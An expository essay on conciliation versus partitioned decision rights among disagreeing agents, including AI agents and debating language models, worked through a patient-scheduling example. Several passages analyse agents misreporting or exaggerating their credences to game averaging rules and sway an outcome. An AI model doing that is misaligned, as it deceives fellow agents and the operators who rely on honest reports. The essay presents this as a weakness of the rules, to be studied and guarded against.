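# Conciliation and partition: how AI agents that disagree can move towards each other or divide the decisions

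## Two responses to disagreement between agents

Agents that work for the same person, or towards the same goal, can disagree about what would help, even after they have explained all their reasons to each other. They may be doctors on a ward, members of a committee or AI systems that share a task. Philosophers ask what an agent should believe once it learns that an equally competent agent thinks otherwise. They took up this question as a group only in the present century, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018). Economists and political theorists have more often asked which agent should get to decide. These two questions lead to two responses, in which the agents either move their opinions towards each other or divide the decisions between them.

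For example, two AI agents might look after a patient who is recovering from a knee operation. Agent A manages her treatment and agent B manages her appointments, and both want only her recovery. She has physiotherapy in the mornings, and A proposes moving it to the evenings. A has a credence of 0.9 that the change would help her and B has a credence of 0.3, where a credence is how probable an agent takes a claim to be, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). Rescheduling has drawbacks, so both agents accept that the move is worth making only if the probability that it helps is above 0.5.

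The agents can conciliate, which means revising their opinions towards each other's. The strongest form of conciliation is the equal-weight rule, which philosophers usually model as averaging the two credences. Here the average is (0.9 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.6. Both agents now think the move would probably help, and because 0.6 is above the threshold, the physiotherapy moves to the evening.

Alternatively, the agents can keep their opinions and partition the decisions. *Specific and General Knowledge, and Organizational Structure* (Jensen and Meckling, 1992) defines a decision right as "the right to decide on and to take an action". An agent with the decision right over a question settles it, whatever the others think. An agent's domain is the set of questions over which it holds that right, and a partition is a division of decisions into domains with exactly one agent deciding in each. If B has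 the decision right over the calendar, the session stays in the morning because B's 0.3 is too low. If the hospital had counted the timing of physiotherapy as treatment, which is A's domain, A would have moved the session. The opinions are the same in both cases, so the result depends only on how the hospital divided the decisions.

An agent is steadfast if it keeps its opinion when a peer disagrees. Steadfast agents can accept a partition, because dividing the decisions doesn't require any of them to change its opinion.

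### Facts, values and interests

The threshold of 0.5 already contains a value judgement. Let p be the probability that the move helps, G the gain if it does and L the loss if it does not. The move is worth making when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which means p must be greater than L / (G + L). This threshold is 0.5 when G and L are equal. If B thinks a wasted evening is three times as bad as a useful one is good, B's threshold is 0.75, and the agents can agree on a credence of 0.6 and still want different things done. Their remaining disagreement is over how much the patient's evenings matter, not over facts, so averaging credences cannot resolve it.

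The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy limits its discussion to disputes in which there is a fact of the matter, or in which the parties can reasonably think there is one, and leaves out matters of taste. Its arguments for conciliation may also apply to disputes about values, but someone would have to show that they do. A partition works the same way for disputes about facts and disputes about values, because the owner of the calendar uses its own credence and threshold.

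A conflict of interest is different, because it can lead an agent to misreport what it believes. Suppose B's operator marks it down for every appointment it reschedules. B might then believe 0.9 and report 0.3. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) model a similar motive in an employee who recommends projects to a superior and sometimes chooses the one that brings him perks, a better career or less work, at the superior's expense. A can't tell from the outside whether B's report is sincere, and if A takes a false report for an honest opinion and moves towards it, A's new estimate will be closer to a number that nobody believes.

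### Why move towards a peer

An epistemic peer is an agent as well informed and as reliable on the question as oneself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists ability, evidence, background knowledge, time, distraction and bias among the factors that affect how likely an agent is to be right. Peers can differ on these factors, because an advantage in one can make up for a shortfall in another.

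"As reliable" can mean as likely to be right overall, or as likely to be right when the two disagree. A person may think that a friend is as likely as she is to judge correctly whether the planet is warming, and yet be 95 per cent sure that, if the friend denies it, the friend is wrong. Suppose two students, Janice and Danny, have kept a record of the maths problems on which their answers differed. Each was right on 40 per cent of them, and both were wrong on the rest. When they next differ, Danny has no reason to favour his own answer. A and B therefore need to know how often each was right when they disagreed, rather than how accurate each was overall.

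If that record is even, B's opinion is evidence for A that A may have made a mistake. Had A never considered evening sessions, a reliable colleague's doubts about them would have been a reason for doubt, and it is hard to see why they should stop being one merely because A formed a view first. If both agents worked from the same records, a gap between 0.9 and 0.3 suggests that at least one of them misjudged those records, and A has nothing apart from the disagreement itself to show that it was B. Kelly (2010) states the resulting view, that one should give a peer's opinion the same weight as one's own. The agents then average their confidence in a single claim, not the session times they favour.

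Some philosophers reject this view, and the equal-weight rule has been debated at length. In an earlier paper, *Epistemic Significance of Disagreement*, Kelly (2006) argued that once an agent has thoroughly examined the evidence and arguments, a peer's strong disagreement does not by itself undermine the agent's view. At least one line of work in economics assumes steadfastness. *Authority versus Persuasion* (Van den Steen, 2008) models a manager and an employee who have no private information and start from different beliefs. Both accept that people sometimes disagree, and neither changes their beliefs on meeting the other, so the question is what the manager does next.

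### Why give the decision to one agent

Partition can serve as a truce between agents with different aims. The political philosopher Goodin (1988), in *What Is So Special about Our Fellow Countrymen?*, gives a reason for it that holds even when everybody has the same impartial aim. He asked how anyone can have special duties, to patients or pupils or fellow citizens, if morality requires everyone to treat everyone alike. He answered that these are "distributed general duties", which everybody owes but which the community assigns to particular people to carry out.

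Goodin's main illustration is a swimmer drowning in front of hundreds of people on a beach, none of whom is obviously closer or a stronger swimmer than the rest. If they all plunge in, they get in each other's way and several people drown instead of one. So the appointed lifeguard goes. Those who appoint lifeguards will naturally look for good swimmers, but in Goodin's account the lifeguard's responsibility comes only from the appointment. He argues similarly that although some doctors are better than others, "any one is better than all at once", so hospital patients do better when each has a particular doctor than when every doctor divides her time equally among all the patients.

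Others may replace an appointed agent that does its job badly, but Goodin puts that decision at another level and in another forum. While the swimmer is in the water, bystanders should keep clear unless the lifeguard's incompetence is gross and obvious. By the same reasoning, if A thinks that B schedules badly, A should complain to whoever drew up the domains rather than quietly rebook the session. In the abstract of a later talk at Stockholm University, Goodin defends a general duty to let others do their duty, and holds that we owe it primarily to the people whom the other's duty protects. A would therefore owe its restraint more to the patient than to B.

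This arrangement can leave a duty unperformed. If the lifeguard botches the rescue, onlookers may stand and watch because the job was hers. A clerical error may leave a patient on no doctor's list. Goodin therefore adds back-up responsibilities, under which the general duty falls back on the whole group when the assigned agent fails or when nobody assigned one. Any partition needs a rule of this kind to cover such cases. Nobody on the beach disputes that the swimmer needs rescuing. Goodin's argument explains why one agent should act and the others hold back, but it gives no reason to think that the agent who acts has the better opinion.

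AI developers have met the same problem. In Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025), a lead agent splits a user's question into parts and hands them to subagents that search in parallel. Early versions of the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on the supply chains of 2025. In response, the developers had the lead agent give each subagent an objective and clear task boundaries. The subagents plainly had no rival aims, and the trouble was that they lacked assignments. This is a company's account of its own product, and it includes no count of how often the failure occurred.

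To work out which agent should get which domain, Jensen and Meckling start from how hard it is to transfer knowledge. A decision goes better when the decider knows what bears on it, so we can either send the knowledge to the agent with the decision right or give the decision right to the agent with the knowledge. Prices and quantities are easy to send, but familiarity with one machine or one patient is not. A credence is a single number, about the easiest thing for one agent to send another, but much of the knowledge behind it may never be sent. If A's 0.9 rests on weeks of watching how the patient's knee behaves after breakfast, that is a reason to let A decide.

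However the domains are divided, a decision in one can affect what matters in another. This effect is called a spillover. For example, if B moves the session, A has to change the time of the painkillers. Spillovers can do enough harm to make a partition fail, even when the agents respect it. Bester (2004), in *Externalities and the Allocation of Decision Rights*, treats authority as the right to make decisions that have such effects, and looks for the assignment of authority that minimizes the resulting losses. In his model, the superior chooses large projects and leaves small ones to the subordinate. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent systems were poorly suited to work with many dependencies between agents.

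### Listening and still deciding alone

Conciliation applies to what agents believe, and partition to what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difference with a doctor, Laksha, whose colleagues cannot tell whether surgery or medication would be better for her patient. She should suspend judgement about which is better, but she cannot suspend treatment, because spending days thinking about surgery means choosing not to operate during those days.

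So the two responses combine easily. B can own the calendar, hear A out, move from 0.3 to 0.6 and reschedule the session, while keeping what Aghion and Tirole call formal authority, the right to decide. If B regularly approves whatever A suggests, A has what they call real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate but chooses not to when the subordinate knows much more and the two have similar enough aims. A partition assigns formal authority, and an agent that conciliates within it shifts some of its real authority to whoever persuades it.

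Organisations normally combine authority with persuasion. Van den Steen quotes Herbert Simon's remark of 1947 that in practice "authority is liberally admixed with suggestion and persuasion", and works out when a manager gains from using both. Suppose an employee is 70 per cent sure that an order is wrong. By obeying he expects to lose 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 of what the right decision is worth to him, so he obeys only if he would lose at least that much by disobeying. If his confidence falls to 60 per cent, the expected loss from obeying falls to 0.2. Weak authority that would have failed alone can therefore succeed after some persuasion. If authority is strong enough to secure obedience anyway, persuasion adds less, and a failed attempt can harden the employee's resistance. Even then the manager has a motive to persuade, because people work harder on a project they believe in (the model assumes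 that effort is worth more when the decision is right). If A had the right to move the session and B had the job of finding an evening therapist, A would do well to convince B first.

The two responses compete only where the group's action depends on agreement. If the session moves whenever the average credence is above 0.5, nobody owns the calendar, and the average of 0.6 moves the session even though B would have refused as sole owner. If both agents must consent to a move, the session stays in the morning for as long as they disagree. The consent rule therefore favours whichever agent prefers the current arrangement, although it looks neutral.

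### Stability and manipulability

An arrangement is stable if no agent gains by leaving it and neither another exchange nor one stubborn member overturns it. Averaging can quickly fail this test. Suppose A conciliates while B stays at 0.3. After one exchange, A is at 0.6 and favours the move. If they compare opinions and A averages again, A drops to 0.45 and opposes it, although B has offered no new evidence. A careful reasoner would count B's opinion once, but if A simply averages with whatever B currently reports, A counts that opinion every time and ends up arbitrarily close to 0.3.

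Partitions have a different weakness, which is that agents are most tempted to interfere in each other's domains in the disputes where they most need a partition. Van den Steen (2010), in *Disagreement and the Allocation of Control*, finds that people value control because they believe their own decisions are better, and that they value it more the more they disagree. Suppose, for the patient's agents, that a helpful move gains 1 and a useless one loses 1. A, at 0.9, expects a net gain of 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 from the move, so control of the calendar is worth 0.8 to A. B expects a net loss of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so control is worth 0.4 to B. If their credences were 0.6 and 0.4, control would be worth only 0.2 to each.

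An arrangement is manipulable if an agent can get an outcome it prefers by misreporting its view, misleading others or making threats. Suppose that the average of the reported credences settles the matter. B, who sincerely thinks the move is a mistake, reports 0.05 instead of 0.3. The average falls to 0.475 and the session stays where it is. A can respond by reporting 1, which raises the average to 0.525, and B can then report 0. The average is now exactly 0.5, so the move fails, and neither report gives any information about physiotherapy. Galton (1907), in *One Vote, One Value*, complained that an average gives cranks power in proportion to their crankiness, and preferred the median estimate. With only two agents the median is the average, so his remedy needs at least three. B has a reason to misreport only if it has privately remained steadfast. If it had really moved to 0.6, it would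 want the session moved and would have no reason to misreport.

A rule is strategy-proof if no agent can ever gain by misreporting. A partition in which B decides without listening to anyone is strategy-proof, since A's reports make no difference, but it ignores everything A knows. Once B listens, A can gain by exaggerating. If B gives A's opinion a weight of 0.3 and its own a weight of 0.7, an honest report of 0.9 from A brings B to 0.48, and the session stays in the morning. A report of 1 brings B to 0.51, and the session moves.

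## Two equals split the difference

The standard example of conciliation is a restaurant bill. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemology of Disagreement*, imagines five friends who add a 20 per cent tip and split the total equally. One does the sum in her head and gets $43 each, and another gets $45. The two have done this for years, and when their answers differed, each was right as often as the other. Tonight neither is unusually tired or has drunk more wine than the other, and both feel about as sure of their answers as usual.

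Christensen thinks that the first friend should now give $43 and $45 roughly equal credence. A calculation supports him. Suppose each friend gets such sums right 95 per cent of the time, their errors are independent, and two wrong answers never match. The probability that the first is right and the second wrong is 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, and the reverse is equally probable. The probability that both are wrong is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Once they know that they disagree, each answer has a probability of 0.0475 / 0.0975, or about 0.49, of being right, and the probability that both are wrong is about 0.03. The first friend's credence in $43 should therefore fall from 0.95 to 0.49, although she has learnt nothing about the meal or the prices.

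Christensen tests the idea that reasonable people can weigh the same evidence differently on harder questions. In his example, two doctors in the same practice have examined the same patient. One theory of the illness is simpler, and the other fits the data a little better. The first doctor puts 65 per cent on the simpler theory, and her colleague puts 65 per cent on the other. Treatment based on the simpler theory would be excruciatingly painful. If the first doctor grants that the evidence supports her colleague's figures just as well as her own, she can hardly order that treatment merely because she happened to arrive at hers. She must either think that her colleague misjudged the evidence or move towards her colleague's view.

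### Why an agent should not favour its own answer

The first friend might reply that $45 is the wrong answer, so her companion must have slipped this time. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, applies this reasoning to two people who judge a long series of horse races. They begin as peers and compare verdicts, but never learn the official results. Suppose the first judge is entitled to be 70 per cent confident that she is right whenever they disagree. After 100 disagreements, she should expect to have been right in about 70. If she treats the races as independent, she should be more than 99.9 per cent sure that she was right in most. She would then have concluded that she is the better judge without checking a single result, which Elga thinks is absurd. If she favoured her own opinion less strongly, she would still reach this conclusion, but after more disagreements.

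Under Elga's exact rule, an agent that discovers a disagreement should set aside its reasoning about the disputed question and ask how likely it would have thought itself to be right in such a disagreement, given everything it has learnt about the circumstances. That probability should now be its confidence that it is right. For example, if A knows that B can't think straight in hot weather, and A would have expected to be right in 80 per cent of their hot-weather disagreements, A can be 80 per cent confident that it is right when they disagree on a hot day.

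This condition also deals with absurd answers. Suppose one friend calculates that each person owes $28 for a modest dinner and the other says $280. Before doing the sum, the first friend would have said that an answer that strikes her as insane is probably wrong, so she can stick with $28. But if her companion finds $28 just as insane, and each has been right equally often in many such disputes, she should again put her chance of being right at 50 per cent.

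The rule differs from averaging, which treats every difference between two credences as a disagreement, even when each supports the other. Christensen's *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* describes a person who lowers her credence slightly, to 0.92, to allow for mistakes. She then learns that a peer has reached 0.91 in much the same way. Averaging would lower her credence to 0.915. But the peer's answer is a sign that she did not make a mistake, so she should go above 0.92.

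Elga also has to explain why his rule doesn't make people give up nearly all their opinions on politics and ethics, where they can always find clever opponents. He answers that they seldom regard those opponents as peers. Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, but they have also disagreed about souls, rights and the treatment of terminally ill infants. Ann thinks Beth got most of those questions wrong, so even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, she doesn't expect Beth to be right. This seems true of how people behave, but it fits poorly with the horse race example, because Ann is rating Beth lower for answers that Ann can't check independently. By the same reasoning, A could stop listening to B about physiotherapy after enough arguments about painkillers and sleep.

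### The original evidence

Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, accepts that the horse-race judges should suspend judgement. He objects to making equal weight a general rule, because the result then depends only on the two opinions and not on the evidence behind them. Suppose two people study the same large body of evidence, which supports a credence of 0.2. One arrives at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. Under the equal-weight rule both end at 0.5, so the person who judged the evidence correctly moves as far as the person who misjudged it.

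In another of Kelly's cases, both peers are wrong in the same direction. The evidence supports a credence of 0.3, but one peer reaches 0.7 and the other 0.9, and they average these to 0.8. According to Kelly, the equal-weight rule makes 0.8 reasonable, although neither peer's credence was reasonable before and they have exchanged only mistaken opinions. Under this rule, two overconfident agents could justify each other's confidence.

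Kelly thinks that even the person who was right should take the disagreement into account. He imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a theorem and shows it to one colleague after another, all of whom independently declare it unsound. She should become less sure of the theorem, because people who make mistakes in proofs often can't see them. On his total-evidence view, a reasonable credence depends on both the original evidence and the opinions people formed in response to it. In the case of 0.2 and 0.8, both people should end up somewhere between 0.2 and 0.5. As more peers weigh in independently, their opinions make up a larger share of the total evidence, until the original evidence hardly matters.

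It isn't obvious how an agent could follow the advice that whoever judged correctly should move less, since both will think they judged correctly. Kelly's answer is that reasoners can to some extent recognize when they have reasoned well, although feeling certain doesn't guarantee it. The practical lesson for A and B may be to recheck the patient's records before settling on a number, because that can show whether 0.2 or 0.8 is better supported, which they can't learn by comparing their opinions.

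In the same paper as the 0.92 example, Christensen replies that Kelly asks too much of a rule about disagreement. The rule covers how an agent should respond to one piece of evidence, a peer's disagreement. If an accountant enters a wrong figure and then adds the column correctly, the rules of addition are not to blame for the wrong total. Similarly, the peers who settle on 0.8 have responded properly to each other but still hold an unreasonable belief, because they misread the evidence at the start. The person who began at 0.8 had two reasons to lower their confidence, the evidence and the peer's opinion, and neglected the evidence.

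Christensen then asks why the person at 0.2, who was right, should move all the way to 0.5. An outsider who knew the evidence and both opinions would stop short of that, since one of the two opinions confirms what the evidence supports. But the person at 0.2 cannot count her own opinion as confirmation of itself. He compares her to someone in a drug trial who may have taken a pill that impairs algebraic reasoning without the taker noticing. That possibility gives her a reason to doubt her own answer to an algebra problem, but doesn't give other people a reason to doubt theirs.

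The reply rests on what Christensen calls Independence, the principle that an agent should not rely on the reasoning behind its own opinion when deciding how seriously to take a peer's. Chaturvedi and Kashyap argue in *Conciliation without Command* that Kelly needs a similar principle. If the mathematician could rely on her proof when judging her colleagues, the proof would entail that they were all wrong, and she would have no reason to become less sure.

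Independence has its own difficult cases. Justin (2025), in *More Hope for Conciliationism*, adapts one from Kelly, in which Max, an editor who is normally well informed about history, says that the Black Death never happened. His colleague Rory surely shouldn't lower her confidence, yet her best reason for dismissing Max is the evidence that it did happen. Christensen answers that someone who makes such an odd claim is probably joking or has lost a bet, and that Rory can conclude this about Max without relying on her view of the Black Death. Justin prefers to narrow the principle, so that an agent sets aside only the reasoning that the disagreement calls into question.

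Given these arguments, the equal-weight rule is strongest for questions like the restaurant bill, where two agents have a shared record and neither can see much of how the other went wrong. The case for stopping at the average weakens as the agents can re-examine more of the evidence together.

### Agreement without averaging

Economists usually start from a different situation, in which both agents reason perfectly but have seen different things. The central result is Aumann's 1976 theorem. As Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026) summarise it in *Change My View?*, two rational agents who begin with the same prior beliefs must hold the same credence in an event once their credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows this, and so on without end. The agents need not reveal their evidence. When A hears B's credence,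 A learns something about what B has seen, and the exchange continues until neither can infer anything more from the other's latest credence.

The two agents need not settle on the average. Suppose A and B both start at 0.5 on whether evening physiotherapy would help. A has private evidence that takes it to 0.9, and B has separate private evidence that takes it to 0.3. Their evidence is easiest to combine using odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A's odds are 0.9 / 0.1 = 9 and B's are 0.3 / 0.7 = 3/7. The prior odds were 1, so each figure is also the strength of that agent's evidence. If the two pieces of evidence are independent given the truth, the combined odds are 9 × 3/7 = 27/7, which is a credence of 27/34, or about 0.79, compared with an average of 0.6. The earlier version of B had a threshold of 0.75 because it counted a wasted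 evening as three times as bad as a useful one was good. At that threshold, the session stays in the morning if the agents average their credences and moves to the evening if they combine their evidence.

The combined credence can even lie outside the range of the original two. If both agents had reached 0.7 from separate evidence, the combined odds would be 7/3 × 7/3 = 49/9, a credence of about 0.84. Averaging would leave them at 0.7, even though two separate sources supported the same conclusion.

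Aumann's theorem doesn't settle the argument between Christensen and Kelly, because his agents disagree only when they have different information. Given the same prior and the same restaurant bill, they would reach the same figure at once. The friends saw the same bill and still disagreed, because at least one of them made a mistake.

The assumptions are also hard to meet, because real agents rarely share a prior and exact Bayesian reasoning soon takes more computation than is available. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel, Gupta and Roth, 2024) replaces these assumptions with conditions on calibration. Roughly speaking, this means that about 70 per cent of the claims to which an agent assigns 0.7 should turn out to be true, whatever the other agent has just reported. The agents take turns announcing their estimates until these are close enough.

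Suppose B hears A's estimate and answers with one that is at least 0.1 away. If B's answers are calibrated in this way, their average squared error is lower than A's by at least 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Squared error starts no higher than 1 and cannot fall below 0, so gaps of that size can't last much beyond 100 rounds on average. The guarantee applies over a long run of conversations, not to each one, and an agent that exaggerates its estimates breaks the calibration condition. But an operator can check calibration against a record, which isn't possible for a prior.

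When people have different priors, shared evidence can even move their beliefs further apart. Freeborn and colleagues cite polls from before and after the United States Senate hearing of September 2018, at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Before the hearing, 42 per cent of the public were unsure whom to believe, 32 per cent believed Ford and 26 per cent believed Kavanaugh. Days later, 22 per cent were unsure, 45 per cent believed Ford and 33 per cent believed Kavanaugh, and people had taken sides largely along party lines. The polls didn't measure how well viewers reasoned, but in Freeborn's earlier formal models, fully rational agents who see identical evidence also split in this way when their background beliefs differ.

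### Repeated averaging and the agent that never moves

If two agents average their credences once, they meet at 0.6 and stop. Agents in a larger group, or agents that move only part of the way, have to repeat the step. In DeGroot's 1974 model, every agent replaces its credence each round with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' current credences. Suppose A and B each give their own credence a weight of 0.7 and the other's 0.3. After one round, A is at 0.72 and B is at 0.48. The gap shrinks by the same factor every round, and both approach 0.6.

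The agents' credences will converge if each agent's opinion can reach every other agent, directly or through intermediaries, and at least one agent gives some weight to its own view. Without the second condition, A and B could adopt each other's credences in every round, swapping 0.9 and 0.3 for ever.

Agents that give less weight to others' opinions have more influence on where the group converges, so the result is not always the plain average. If A weighs the two opinions equally, while B gives its own a weight of 0.9 and A's only 0.1, B has five times A's influence on the final figure, and they settle at (0.9 + 5 × 0.3) / 6 = 0.4. The session stays in the morning. An observer would see that both agents revised their opinions and reached agreement, but might not notice that B moved only from 0.3 to 0.4 while A came down from 0.9.

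If B never moves, A drifts towards B's 0.3, with a credence of 0.3 + 0.6 / 2ⁿ after n rounds. Adding more conciliators delays this but doesn't prevent it. Suppose nine agents start at 0.9 and one stays at 0.3, and in each round the nine adopt the average of all ten. The gap between them and the stubborn agent shrinks by a tenth each round. After eleven rounds the nine are at about 0.49, compared with an original average of 0.84 for all ten, and they oppose a move they had all favoured.

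The fault comes from the repetition, because Elga's and Christensen's arguments give an agent no reason to move again when a peer repeats an opinion. An agent that conciliates can avoid the fault by recording the credences its peers held before they talked and counting each one once. Language models can lack this safeguard, since they can revise towards their peers' answers every time they read them.

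### The order of averaging and learning

Averaging is unstable in another way, even when both agents are sincere and average only once. Suppose the patient sleeps well after a trial evening session, and that this is twice as likely if evening sessions help her as if they don't. The evidence has a likelihood ratio of 2, so it doubles an agent's odds that the sessions help.

If A and B average first, they start from 0.6, which is odds of 1.5. The evidence doubles the odds to 3, a credence of 0.75. If they take in the evidence first, A's odds go from 9 to 18, a credence of about 0.947, and B's go from 3/7 to 6/7, a credence of about 0.462. The average of those is about 0.70. The initial opinions and the evidence are the same in both cases, but the order changes the result by almost 0.05. If the threshold for moving the session were 0.72, the order would decide whether it moved. Anyone who controlled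 when the agents averaged could influence the outcome without misleading either of them.

Geometric averaging, in which the agents multiply their odds and take the square root, removes this dependence. Starting from odds of 9 and 3/7, they get √(27/7), or about 1.96, a credence of 0.66. The evidence then doubles the odds to about 3.93, a credence of 0.80. If they update before averaging, they get √(18 × 6/7), which is also about 3.93. The order makes no difference because √(2a × 2b) always equals 2 × √(ab).

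The drawback of geometric averaging is that extreme opinions count for more. If B reports a credence of 0, its odds are 0 and so is the result unless A is certain, which gives B a veto. If A's credence is 0.9, even a report of 0.01 from B pulls the joint credence down to about 0.23, while an ordinary average would be 0.455. Geometric averaging therefore suits honest agents who receive evidence at different times, but is a poor choice if one of them might exaggerate.

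Either method can also make an agent's beliefs inconsistent if the agent applies it to only some of them. If A lowers its credence that evenings would help from 0.9 to 0.6 but leaves its credence that they would not at 0.1, the two add up to 0.7 instead of 1. *The Mix Matters*, by Justin, Šešelja and colleagues, discusses a less obvious version of this problem, in which two people are peers on one claim but not on related ones.

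### Exaggeration and the median

Under the ordinary average, two agents that exaggerate as far as they can will report 1 and 0, so the average is 0.5 whatever they believe. The session moves only if the average is above 0.5, so B always wins. If the hospital had set the threshold at 0.4, A would always win. In either case the agents appear to be pooling their opinions, but the hospital has in effect given one of them the right to decide by choosing the threshold.

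Agents can also influence a conciliator without misreporting anything. Freeborn and colleagues studied a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and award a badge to replies that change their minds. A language model sorted the replies by rhetorical strategy. Replies were more likely to win the badge if they conceded points or showed empathy, less likely if they challenged the poster's assumptions, and slightly less likely if they relied on logic and evidence. The study shows only a correlation, and posters may not report every change of mind. Even so, an opponent that learns to sound accommodating may win larger concessions than its evidence justifies.

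Galton's remedy, the median, works once there are three agents. Suppose a third agent, C, has a credence of 0.6. The median of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 is 0.6. If B reports 0 instead of 0.3, the median is still 0.6, whereas the average would fall from 0.6 to 0.5. B can change the median only by reporting more than 0.6, which would move the result further from its own view.

In 1980 Moulin proved the general result that the median is strategy-proof when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked when each agent has a favourite point on a line and likes outcomes less the further they lie from it on either side. An agent that wants the group's credence to be as close as possible to its own has single-peaked preferences.

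Two agents have no middle report. Moulin's theorem allows them a strategy-proof rule only if somebody adds a fixed number in advance and takes the median of all three. Suppose the hospital chooses 0.5. The median of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9 is 0.5, and B gains nothing by reporting 0. A gains nothing by being honest either, because the result is 0.5 whenever the two reports fall on opposite sides of it. If the hospital had chosen 0.8, the result would have been 0.8 and the session would have moved. The reports affect the result only when both are on the same side of the fixed number, and the rule then picks the one nearer to it. The hospital's number therefore decides in advance the disagreements that A and B most need to settle. Five agents don't need the extra number, because one of their own reports is always in the middle.

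### When peers reject conciliation

Kelly is presumably Christensen's peer in epistemology, and he rejects the equal-weight rule. The rule therefore seems to give a philosopher who accepts it a reason to become less sure of it. Elga (2010) argues in *How to disagree about how to disagree* that conciliatory views can give incoherent advice when the dispute is about disagreement itself.

Knoks (2021), in *Conciliatory Reasoning, Self-Defeat, and Abstract Argumentation*, illustrates the difficulty through the example of a person who believes in both free will and conciliating. Her friend Milo, a metaphysician, denies that we have free will. Her friend Evelyn, an epistemologist, denies that people should give up well-reasoned beliefs because a peer disagrees. If she conciliates with Milo, she should suspend judgement about free will. But if she conciliates with Evelyn, she should stop believing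 in conciliation, and then she no longer has a reason to yield to Milo. She seems to have arguments both for giving up her belief in free will and for keeping it.

A and B could run into the same trouble. Suppose A has a credence of 0.9 that conciliation is the right policy and B has a credence of 0.1. They average, and A's credence in conciliation falls to 0.5. A could then use a rough method for the physiotherapy question, weighting the result of each policy by its credence in that policy. Conciliation gives 0.6 and steadfastness gives 0.9, so A settles on 0.75. If B never moves and A goes on averaging about the policy, A's credence in conciliation falls to 0.3, then 0.2, and eventually almost to 0.1. Its credence about the physiotherapy climbs back towards 0.87, close to the 0.9 it would have held by being steadfast from the start.

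Elga's solution is to exempt the policy from itself, so an agent can compromise on many questions but not on how to respond to disagreement. This looks arbitrary if the only reason for the exemption is that the view needs it. The exemption is easier to defend for A and B, because their operator can fix the procedure before they start and hear complaints about it separately. Any group that lets members renegotiate the voting rule during each vote will have similar problems.

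Knoks thinks that the existing replies either have counterintuitive consequences or change the view too much. Christensen, for example, has suggested that an agent in such a case cannot avoid violating some ideal of rationality. Knoks instead models conciliation with default rules, which hold unless something excludes them. We infer by default that a bird such as Tweety flies, but we exclude that rule when we learn that Tweety is a penguin. Similarly, a diner who calculates $43 may conclude by default that her share is $43, until her friend's answer of $45 excludes the inference. Knoks argues that the model's recommendations are consistent when conciliation is itself disputed. In some cases, the recommendation is to give up the belief in conciliation but still conciliate about free will. He defends this odd-sounding advice by appealing to degrees of confidence. A's move to 0.75 is somewhat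 similar, since an agent that is only half convinced of a policy may still have reason to follow it partway.

Justin divides conciliation into four claims. The first is about who counts as a peer, the second is the Independence principle, and the third gives the two opinions equal weight. The fourth is that evidence about one's own reliability should affect one's opinion on the original question. This claim covers far more than disagreement, including fatigue and the reason-distorting pill. Justin thinks philosophers have not settled whether it is true, but that if it is, conciliation probably follows. On this approach, conciliators do not have to solve every problem about evidence of one's own mistakes on their own. Self-application looks like one of the shared problems, because an agent could also learn that a pill had spoilt its reasoning about how to respond to pills.

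### Does conciliation slow a group down?

A policy that is reasonable for each agent may still be bad for the group, for instance if everybody gives up promising ideas too early. Douven tested this in 2010 with a simulation that Justin, Šešelja and colleagues have reproduced. Each agent holds an opinion between 0 and 1 and receives a noisy reading of the true value in every round. The steadfast agents ignore each other and give equal weight to their previous opinion and the new reading. The conciliators average the opinions within 0.1 of their own, then give that average a weight of 0.9 and the new reading a weight of 0.1. The steadfast agents quickly got moderately close to the truth and then stopped improving. The conciliators took longer but ended up much closer.

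It isn't clear how much of this difference comes from conciliation. The steadfast agents move halfway to each new reading, while the conciliators move only a tenth of the way. An agent that ignored everyone else but gave each reading a weight of 0.1 would also be slow, and would also end up more accurate because the noise in any one reading would hardly affect it. Justin and colleagues similarly complain that the results depend heavily on these weights and that the philosophical debate gives little reason to choose them.

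Their own simulation separates what agents believe from what they investigate. Groups of 3 to 12 agents choose between two slot machines, which stand for rival theories. One machine pays out with probability 0.501 and the other with probability 0.500. In every round, each agent tries a machine 1,000 times, and they all share their data. The conciliators then average their credences, while the steadfast agents do not. A group succeeds if every member is using the better machine after 10,000 rounds.

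When agents always used the machine they currently thought better, the conciliators did significantly worse. They all held the same opinion, so they all tried the same machine. If early bad luck made the better machine look worse, the whole group abandoned it and stopped collecting the data that would have corrected the mistake. In this version, the conciliators agreed faster but were less accurate, the reverse of Douven's result.

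Conciliatory groups did as well as steadfast ones once every agent had a 0.5 per cent chance in each round of trying the machine it thought worse. In another version, agents changed machines only after the other one had looked better for a set number of rounds. Steadfast groups still did better with a delay of 10 rounds. With a delay of 50 rounds, groups of ten conciliators succeeded 93.1 per cent of the time, and steadfast groups of ten succeeded 95.7 per cent of the time.

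In these simple models, everybody reports honestly and the two options barely differ, so the exact percentages mean little for real groups. But A and B could fail in the same way. If their average credence falls below the threshold and they keep every session in the morning, they will never learn how the patient does in the evening. To avoid this, they could agree on a credence and still try an evening session now and then.

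## Language models that debate until they agree

The agents in those simulations averaged numbers. Language models can conciliate more loosely, by reading each other's answers and deciding whether to change their own. In 2023 Yilun Du and colleagues proposed a simple procedure for this, called multi-agent debate, hoping that models would correct each other's mistakes. Researchers were still using it in 2026.

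Suppose a program gives three copies of a model the same maths problem. Each copy first writes out a solution without seeing the others. The program then adds the other two solutions to each copy's prompt, along with an instruction to re-examine its reasoning and give an updated answer. All three reply at once, so each responds to what the others wrote in the previous round. After a fixed number of rounds, the program counts the final answers and returns the most common one.

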